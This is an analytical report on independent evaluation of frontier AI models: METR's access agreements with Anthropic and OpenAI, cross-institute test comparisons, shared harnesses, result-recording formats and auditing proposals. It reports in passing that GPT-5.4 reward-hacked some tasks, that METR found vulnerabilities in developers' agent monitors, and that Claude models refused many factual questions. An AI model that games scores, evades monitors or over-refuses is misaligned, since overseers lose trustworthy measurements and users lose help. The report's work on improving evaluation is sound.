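
### METR's record with developers

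METR has criticised the companies that give it access, which is one reason to trust it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it. In October 2026, METR reviewed how Anthropic's next risk report dealt with misalignment and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both.

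This record is encouraging, but the public cannot see any criticisms METR may have softened or dropped to stay on good terms with a company. It is also unknown how a developer would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

The amount of evidence METR can show has varied more than its willingness to criticise. Sato, who worked on METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, later listed the redactions: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. None affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

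When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report in May, it had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on nonpublic evidence. In November, METR could not publish most of its own best evidence. As METR has moved from testing models to studying how companies build them, more of what it learns has become valuable to competitors. These cases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest a trade-off between an evaluator's access and how much of its evidence it can publish.

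### The agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new terms for outside evaluators that autumn. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to its staff's. McCandlish said the November report came from a separate arrangement that began well before Anthropic's new programme.

On 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, with different rights to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations.

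| Developer and level | Evaluators named | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first level | SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, second level | None | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Anthropic, third level | METR | Similar to employees' | Similar to the second level |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | Within an agreed scope | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

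SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to study what happens inside AI models. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

METR is the only evaluator on both companies' lists. One benefit is that it can notice if a problem at one company also exists at the other. But both companies then rely on the same few people to spot what they have missed. METR also has more to lose from a dispute, because a reputation for being difficult with one developer could lead the other to deny it access.

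As written, the new terms protect METR better than those for its November report. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices, and it can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. The strength of these protections depends on how the categories are defined. If they include whatever speeds up Anthropic's research, the company could remove much the same evidence again.

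The terms came out of a dispute in which, Reuters reported, both companies first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and let evaluators say where their access had been limited.

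Delays matter because results go out of date quickly. If a company's time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, in line with METR's latest trend, a time horizon published three months late would be only a little over half that of the company's best model by then. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an evaluator that hopes to renew its agreement may not feel free to refuse.

Experts told Reuters they were concerned that both companies choose their own evaluators. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's conditions on independence bar evaluators from, for example, owning shares in the developer or receiving funding from it. Free use of Anthropic's models apparently doesn't count as funding, since METR has received it. The conditions protect mainly against financial ties, and less against the risk that a company picks evaluators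 whose methods or opinions it finds comfortable.

### OpenAI's advice to its evaluators

Developers also advise outsiders on how to test. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI argues that an evaluator should first decide what claim a test will support. Like Epoch AI, OpenAI recommends a powerful harness to find the most a model can do, and a standard harness, or a fixed set of harnesses, to compare models. It also says that a test of safeguards should match the skill and resources of a realistic attacker.

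In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. A score from the smaller budget would have understated the danger.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to check how a model achieved its score. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about six hours after METR stopped counting those successes. The playbook draws attention to this correction, which made OpenAI's own model look worse.

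The guidance also works against OpenAI's interests in tests of dangerous abilities, because strong elicitation makes a low score harder to get. The conflict of interest is sharper in comparisons between companies. OpenAI gives its own Codex CLI as an example of a harness that could be used for every developer's coding agents. Codex is open source, so outsiders can inspect it, but OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it than other developers' models are, and GPT-5.4 did score higher with Codex in CAIS's tests. Testing every model with Codex could therefore favour OpenAI even if everyone followed the rules. Using several standard harnesses, which OpenAI also suggests, would reduce the problem.

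OpenAI asks evaluators testing its models' capabilities to include at least one run with Codex, and it shares specific guidance on getting the best results from its models. If another developer offers less help, its models will look worse than they should. To account for this, readers would need to see the guidance, or at least know who received it.

A developer often knows something the evaluator doesn't, so refusing its advice isn't a good answer. For instance, OpenAI was right that the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness held its models back. An evaluator can run both its own setup and the one the developer recommends, then publish both scores. That costs more, but it would show readers how much the advice changed the result.

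### Why access goes to so few evaluators

Each additional outsider who learns a company's secrets increases the risk that they will be leaked or stolen. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer would still take such incidents into account. If each evaluator had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 4% with two evaluators and about 18% with ten.

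This gives companies a reason to prefer evaluators they already know. METR has tested models for several of them for years and has a published policy on confidential information. A new group would have to earn companies' trust without the access it needs to demonstrate its skill. Each investigation also takes up the time of the developer's own experts, which favours the same few groups. METR believes the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely were the people at the company who knew the most about measuring the acceleration of AI research. If five groups had wanted to do the same study, those two researchers probably couldn't have helped them all.

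Outside evaluators also depend on a small pool of qualified people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* says METR's most immediate concern is that the number of people able to evaluate frontier systems independently isn't growing fast enough. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which summarizes Business Insider's interview with Barnes, reports that METR has a staff of 35 and advertises salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes wants METR to be many times larger and says it can raise the money but can't find enough of the right people.

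METR's accounts of its fundraising support this. The $71 million in new commitments is enough to pay 141 people that top salary for a year, before any other costs, and 141 is about four times METR's current staff. The six employees with access to Anthropic are about a sixth of that staff, and METR also has to staff its work at OpenAI and continue its time-horizon measurements.

Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, finds the same shortage more widely. Too few people have the skills to staff the kind of oversight that Massachusetts legislators have proposed, and training more could take longer than many people realise. Independence rules may make the shortage worse. Much of the relevant experience is inside the companies, where staff often own shares, so some of the best-qualified candidates would have to give up a lot of money to become evaluators.

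Hiring more evaluators would not solve the whole problem, because developers decide which groups to admit. But the shortage of evaluators makes it harder to demand that developers admit more groups, since a company can reasonably ask who the additional evaluators would be.

### Models the public can't use

Outside evaluators need an invitation to test an unreleased model. This used to mainly delay their tests, because a model under test would usually be on sale within weeks. It is a bigger problem if companies use their strongest models internally for months, as Anthropic was doing when METR studied it. METR's report refers to three such models by the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October.

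With released models alone, thezvi writes, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. The company's internal models make that explanation much harder to sustain. An analyst who had every public score and made no mistakes could still have reached the wrong conclusion about the company's rate of progress.

Kinniment and colleagues covered only public models in METR's capability update two weeks later, so their chart can't show how far ahead Anthropic's internal models are. METR has worked with both sets of models, but readers have no common test on which to compare them.

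Invitations also affect which companies the public learns about. Anthropic gave METR access, which led to a worrying report about the company. No comparable study exists for its rivals, which may be accelerating as quickly or faster. A developer that expects an unwelcome finding can avoid it without redacting anything, by not inviting evaluators.

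## Repeating measurements and recording where scores come from

Evaluators can make the public less dependent on any single evaluator without waiting for developers to grant more access. They can repeat one another's tests, share software, keep test questions from developers, and record who did each part of the work. When three government institutes tested the same model in 2024, their scores on one benchmark at first differed by up to 6.5 points, and they removed most of the difference by comparing logs. But such comparisons are rare and have mostly used open models, which outsiders can test without the developer's consent.

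### Comparing laboratories

Chemists and engineers check their measurements with interlaboratory comparisons. An organiser sends the same item, such as a steel sample, to several laboratories, and each measures it several times. The organiser then estimates separately how much one laboratory's results vary when it repeats the measurement and how much results differ between laboratories.

If each laboratory measures the item n times, the variance between laboratories is

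B = V − W/n

where V is the variance of the laboratories' average results and W is the typical variance within one laboratory. The subtraction is necessary because the averages would differ a little by chance even if all the laboratories worked in exactly the same way.

Suppose three laboratories each test a model four times. Their average scores are 70, 74 and 78, and each laboratory's own runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance of the three averages, V, is 16, and the part expected from variation between runs, W/n, is 1. The variance between laboratories, B, is therefore 15, a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. A laboratory that saw only its own runs would have thought its average accurate to about a point. More runs would have made it more confident without reducing the differences between laboratories.

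This spread combines the evaluator effect and the interaction between evaluator and model from the earlier score equation. Laboratories can separate the two only by testing several models.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes came close to this design in October and November 2024. All three tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores:

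| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

To explain the gap on GSM8K, the institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answers differently and allowed different amounts of reasoning. Correcting these differences reduced the standard deviation of the three scores from 3.4 points to 0.9.

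The SQuAD2.0 scores still differed because the institutes had chosen different levels of elicitation. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt, while the others gave it basic instructions. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, but the British and American institutes had stated margins of only 0.4 and 0.3. Those margins are about what the number of questions alone would produce, and they don't cover the choice of prompt, which mattered far more.

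Three laboratories are too few to measure a spread well, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The pilot is better evidence that evaluators can find the causes of a disagreement when they share their logs. Two published scores alone would not have been enough to find those causes, as with the unexplained ten-point gap on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

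### The later joint exercises

The institutes' network has ten members and has published two more joint exercises. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Singapore led the second, which tested whether two open models' safeguards held up in ten languages. It ran all the tests, while Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones on slightly different computer setups. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), people at the participating institutes checked the grading more thoroughly by regrading answers that an AI model had already graded. They disagreed with the model on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages,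 including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the model had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

The third exercise tested agents. In its cybersecurity part, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks from two benchmarks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). All three started from the same settings, and each then changed one setting at a time.

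Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect in the main analysis. Higher temperatures lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped, even though one model had reached the limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark. But a higher limit helped considerably in the British hacking test that OpenAI cites, so evaluators can't assume that a limit that suits one model will suit the next.

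The exercise was a weaker test of the institutes. The best-fitting statistical model had terms for tasks, benchmarks, models and settings but not for the institute, so it does not estimate how much the results depended on who ran the test. In another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, the human graders could see the AI graders' verdicts, which probably made the humans more likely to agree with them.

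Joint exercises can also look broader than they are. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports on all three exercises to record who designed and who ran each part. The leading institutes ran models in every exercise. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the third, but according to the reports, the lead institute ran them, and the reports don't mention Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Nine institutes and offices took part in the second exercise, but most languages had only one set of test runs.

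The reports may omit some of the participants' work, and Canada may have preferred its role. Still, an institute that writes tasks but can't run them depends on someone else for the score. Adan and colleagues found the same in twelve African evaluation projects, where evaluators who controlled only the design were at most partly independent.

### When developers test each other

In another form of outside testing, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude models or better. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests of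 whether models make up facts.

A rival developer has the skill and computing power that many outside evaluators lack, and no reason to flatter the models it tests. But it has a reason to find faults in them, and it knows them much less well than its own. The exchange also mainly concerned how models behave rather than how capable they are.

Each company used its own tests, so each test still had only one evaluator. The exchange would be more informative if both companies ran the same tests on both companies' models. If each company's models scored higher when that company ran the test, the gap would show how much developers favour their own models, whether deliberately or because they know them better. Even then, the public would depend on two companies that share an interest in making the industry look safe.

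### New tasks for the same ability

Exposing contamination or errors in a benchmark's questions requires a second set of tasks, written by other people to measure the same ability, because repeating the original benchmark can't reveal either problem.

Even a change of answer format can alter the conclusion. OpenAI's report on o3 included a test of whether models can troubleshoot virology experiments. With one correct answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, in which a model must find every correct answer. o3 then scored 44% and o1 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). Repeating OpenAI's version would probably have shown no improvement again.

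New tasks usually differ in difficulty from the original ones, so scores on the two sets won't match even if both tests are sound. Evaluators need to run several models on both sets of tasks and compare how the models rank and how far apart they score. If the rankings or gaps differ, the original test may be flawed, or the new one may measure something else, as the studies of time horizons outside software do.

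### Common harnesses

When evaluators use the same harness, they depend less on each other's private code and can repeat a test with little effort. Two widely used harnesses are Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore. Both include many public benchmarks.

Without a common harness, the same model can get very different scores, even on a multiple-choice exam. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another.

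Even with the same software, evaluators can end up running different tests. Batzner and colleagues followed the official recipes when they repeated the HELM tests, but for one benchmark the software selected different examples than it had in the official run because the rows of the dataset had changed order.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives much the same advice as Epoch AI and OpenAI on when to adapt the setup to each model. It adds that evaluators should always grade models in the same way, even when the prompts and settings differ. The guidance builds on a draft by CAISI and is meant for outside evaluators, including new ones. It doesn't cover tests of agents in any depth, although the choice of harness matters most in those tests.

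Sharing a harness can also hide errors, because every institute makes the same ones. In the third joint exercise, an AI model checked the transcripts from one of the hacking benchmarks. It found that in about half the runs the agent had tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. It also flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks. If these were faults in the test environment, every institute that used it would have measured too low a success rate, and their scores would have agreed. With two harnesses, as in the 2024 pilot, the institutes might notice such faults.

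### Tasks that developers can't see

Someone other than the developer can keep some or all of a benchmark's questions private to guard against contamination and tuning. Several public bodies now take part in this work.

NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets it keeps sealed. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that experts can take part by submitting datasets and companies by submitting models. The first tests cover models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

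In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, developed with CAISSI, whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI held the data out so that models would not have seen it, and tested about 30 frontier models, the best of which answered about 67% of the questions correctly. But Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers, so it isn't a disinterested holder of the test data.

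Private questions are also hard to keep private. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send it the questions through the developer's own service, where the company could record them. Google DeepMind has tried a way around this, announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The nonprofit AVERI and then Singapore's institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that outsiders can't look into. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

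The enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators still relied on the company's equipment, and Google had to agree to the test. Flash-Lite is also a small, inexpensive model that was already public. The trial shows the method can work, but a developer would risk more by testing its strongest unreleased model this way.

If a benchmark is partly public, evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. The private part has to be large for this to work, as with FrontierMath's holdout set. If each part has 100 questions and the model gets about half of them right, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. With 500 questions in each part, that threshold falls to about 6 points.

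Canada's member of the network recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions for a different reason. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that developers could use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. However, outsiders can't check the hidden questions for mistakes like those in FrontierMath.

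### Transcripts and answers to single tasks

Published transcripts and task-by-task results let others check the grading and redo the calculations without paying for new runs. METR's critics used such data to recalculate its time horizons. Seah and colleagues used their own data to estimate how each model would have done with a smaller token budget, counting a success only if the model had used fewer tokens than that budget. Most successes came well before 2.5 million tokens. The method can't show what a larger budget would have achieved, and it assumes that a model told of the tighter limit would have worked the same way.

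Task-level results also make it easier to compare two evaluators. Suppose a developer reports that its model got 87 of 100 questions right, and an outside evaluator gets 83 for the same model. From the totals alone, the standard error of the 4-point difference is about 5 points. Now suppose both publish their results for each question, and the developer's run was right on five questions that the outside run got wrong, and wrong on one that the outside run got right. The standard error falls to about 2.4 points because the runs agree on the other 94 questions. The difference could still be due to chance, but the same pattern across a few hundred questions could make that unlikely.

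Other researchers can reuse this data for purposes the evaluator never planned. Stanford's AI Measurement Science group has released a large dataset of models' answers to individual questions and, in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, invited teams to predict which questions a model will get right. But reanalysis relies on the original runs, and releasing transcripts can reveal private questions.

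### A record of who did what

Every Eval Ever, the shared format for recording results, keeps each score together with an account of where it came from. This makes the public less dependent on whoever copied the score, though the format doesn't repeat any measurements. Each record covers one run of an evaluation. It describes the source, model, settings and results, and can include the answers to individual questions.

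The following shortened record is illustrative. It describes the invented score of 72% on 200 programming problems, which an outside laboratory measured.

```
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-developer/model-x",
    "inference_platform": "example-developer"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
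    "evaluation_name": "Programming-200",
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false},
    "score_details": {"score": 0.72},
    "generation_config": {"temperature": 0.6}
  }]
}
```

The evaluator relationship is "third_party" because the laboratory didn't build the model. It would be "first_party" if the developer had run the test. Another value, "self", is for people who submit results from their own runs, so it is unclear which value a developer submitting its own results should enter.

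Every entry in this record is correct, but the record does not show that the developer paid for the tasks and recommended the temperature. A full record can name the AI model that graded the answers, and it links to the dataset, where a reader might find out who wrote the tasks. It has no standard field for the funder or the source of the settings. Contributors could add these details as free text, but then nobody could reliably search for them or count them.

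In 2025, Epoch AI tested the mathematical abilities of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* discloses that Google commissioned the work. The format would correctly record Epoch AI as a third party, but that entry wouldn't show Google's role. A commenter proposed separate fields for the evaluator and the dataset creator, which would help, but the format would also need fields for who funded the evaluation and who supplied the settings, and contributors would have to fill them in.

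The existing fields are often empty. In Batzner and colleagues' collection, an average of only 23% of results across the 31 reporting formats included a temperature, and 27% named the company hosting the model. As of May 2026, about 71% of the collection's results had come through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, so an error in how that site's results entered the collection could affect most of the records.

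The format handles conflicting scores well. For example, it keeps both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, so people can see that they differ and look for the cause. Contributors who want to change an accepted record must openly correct or retract it.

Contributors can also send their scores to Hugging Face, where many people download models. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that each score there links to the full record and has a label showing whether the model's author submitted it, someone else submitted it, or someone independently verified it. However, the model's author can hide results on the model's page. If the author hid an unflattering outside score, it would remain in the Every Eval Ever collection, but far fewer people would see it.

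### What developers and evaluators disclose

System cards contain many results that never enter a shared database, so readers depend on how well the developer describes its tests. STREAM is a checklist for describing tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Reed and colleagues, who had helped write STREAM, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025.

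Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion.

The companies also omitted different information. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Adding the human scores changes how worrying Google DeepMind's results look, because its model beat experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

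The assessment involved judgement, and for Gemini only one person made the first assessment. Reed and colleagues sent their findings to the companies for comment before finalising them. The reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time. Their comparison shows that each company could have disclosed more just by copying its rivals' better reporting practices.

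A test can be well described and still be bad, and the description still comes from the developer. STREAM partly addresses this by letting a company withhold sensitive details if an independent party has checked them and says so publicly.

The Canadian advice applies to outside evaluators as well as developers. It asks them to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer. An evaluator who followed it should therefore disclose much of what the single field in Every Eval Ever leaves out.

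It also suggests disclosing different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. For example, an evaluator might tell the public in general terms how to get past a model's safeguards but give the developer full instructions. This is sensible, but the public still has to trust whoever saw the details. The advice is also voluntary, and the incentive to follow it is weakest for those with the most to hide.

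### How to spend 20 runs

Repeating a test uses money that could have gone towards testing another model. Suppose there is enough money for 20 evaluation runs, each testing one model on one benchmark. A single evaluator could test 20 models, or two evaluators could each test the same 10. As a compromise, the first evaluator could test 16 models and the second could repeat four of them, chosen at random.

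We assume standard deviations of 3 points for the interaction between evaluator and model, 2 points for noise between runs, and 6 points for the scatter of models' abilities around a steady upward trend. We also assume that the models come out over the same period under each plan.

| | 20 models, one evaluator | 10 models, two evaluators | 16 models, four repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap between two models | 5.1 points | 3.6 points | 5.1 points if tested once |
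| Standard error of the average gap between evaluators | No estimate | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Uncertainty in the trend, relative to the first plan | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The first plan covers the most models and gives the most precise trend, as long as the evaluator's setup suits old and new models equally well. If it doesn't, the trend will be wrong, and readers won't be able to detect the error from the 20 scores.

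With two evaluators, comparisons between models become more precise because the evaluators' separate errors partly cancel. The plan also shows how far apart the evaluators are on average and how much that gap varies from model to model. It can't separate the interaction from the noise, because each evaluator tests each model only once. To separate them, each evaluator could test five models twice, but that would cover even fewer models. The plan also can't show which evaluator is closer to the truth or reveal an error that both made.

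The example assumes every run costs the same, but a second evaluator also has to set up its software and learn how to test the models. With this extra work, a few repeats are better than none only if the evaluator will be used again or already runs the benchmark for its own purposes.

The first few repeats are the most useful. Repeating the test for one model estimates the gap between evaluators with a standard error of 5.1 points, and repeating it for four models halves that to 2.5. Six more repeats would lower it by only about another point. Since outsiders rarely repeat a published test, even a small random sample of repeats would add a lot to the public record.

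## Who pays for, chooses and requires outside evaluation

Evaluators have a reason to be lenient when the company they test chooses and pays them. In a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India, this arrangement led to widespread false reporting, and a package of reforms reduced it by about four-fifths. Several AI plans that American officials and legislators proposed in 2026 would still have developers hire their own evaluators. The laws that California and New York have already passed mainly require developers to describe their own work.

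### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules required auditors to renew their certificates every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking the measurements properly at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the work.

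Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 in the old one for two years. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
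3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, the compliance rate auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher than the rate in the repeat readings. The new system reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked in both systems at once reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

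Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still make up readings if nobody repeated them, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if they weren't assigned at random. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

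### What carries over to AI

The experiment suggests that conflict-of-interest rules alone are not enough, since Gujarat had such rules and the audit reports were still unreliable. But a central fund would not give evaluators access to unreleased models. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, whereas an AI developer can usually decline an evaluation.

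Random assignment would be harder in AI, where only a handful of groups evaluate frontier models in depth and METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. By comparison, the experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and an audit took about a day in each of three seasons. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. An AI version might therefore rotate evaluators every few years.

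Tests of released models would be easy to repeat, but repeating 20% of them would probably not be enough. If that 20% is chosen at random, an auditor who falsifies ten results has only an 11% chance of escaping every check. But an evaluator that carries out three assessments a year has a 51% chance of going the whole year without a check.

Paying for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. The auditors in Gujarat and the people who checked them used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a consistent difference between their readings suggested false reporting. Two honest AI evaluators can get different scores because their setups differ. If their pay depended on agreement, each would do best to copy the other's setup, including any errors in it. For dangerous abilities, it might work better to cut an evaluator's pay only when a second evaluator, with the same access and budget, finds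 an ability that the first one missed.

### A private audit profession

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that private auditors examine AI companies' safety and security under public supervision. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors have more access and accept less of the company's account without verification.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could detect | Estimated cost |
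|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model through an API, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, company documents and staff interviews | Careless practices and selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
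| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any part of the company | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections as well | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and the two highest levels weren't yet feasible when the paper appeared. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

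For capability scores, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most. At level 1, auditors run their own tests but accept most of what the company tells them. At level 2, they also repeat a sample of the company's evaluations and check that the model they tested is the one in use. That check could have revealed that Meta promoted one version of Llama 4 Maverick and released another.

The paper warns that auditors who compete for a company's contracts may rubber-stamp its claims. It lists other ways to pay for audits, including payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy. It doesn't choose between them, because there is little evidence about how well they work, but it says that at level 3 the money must not come from the audited company. Insurers have a financial interest in accurate assessments, but the paper says insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than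 the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work if governments adopted the idea. (The paper says that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim.)

### Outside tests for every score

A proposal posted on a web forum in 2026 would go further on ordinary benchmarks by having outside bodies run every evaluation that a company reports in a release or system card. The company would submit the model at least a week before release, and the evaluator would commit to publishing the results on release day. If the company wanted its own harness, the evaluator would report that score next to one from a standard setup. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost, and no evaluator would depend on a single funder.

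This would address the delay that leaves readers with only the developer's figures on release day. But the developer would still choose the tests, so it could leave out those on which its model did badly. A fixed list of tests for every developer would deal with this better.

The proposal's main precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Testing is voluntary, and companies take part because good ratings sell cars. The programme has changed its tests repeatedly and marks old and new ratings as not comparable. AI evaluators often fail to mark their results this way.

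AI companies may have less reason to join. They already attract customers with their own scores, and outside tests could produce lower ones. With AI, it is also harder to check that the tested product matches the one on sale, because a company can change a model or its settings after the test without any visible sign. The proposal acknowledges this difficulty.

Accounting is another precedent. After a series of corporate scandals, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body for AI that would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and withdraw accreditation when necessary.

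However, the American reforms still let companies hire their own auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the US securities regulator supported making companies rotate auditors, but this was not adopted. As of 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market the researchers knew of. Accounting is a good precedent for letting outsiders see a company's secrets and for supervising auditors, but it doesn't show how to remove the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their auditors.

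### Government evaluators

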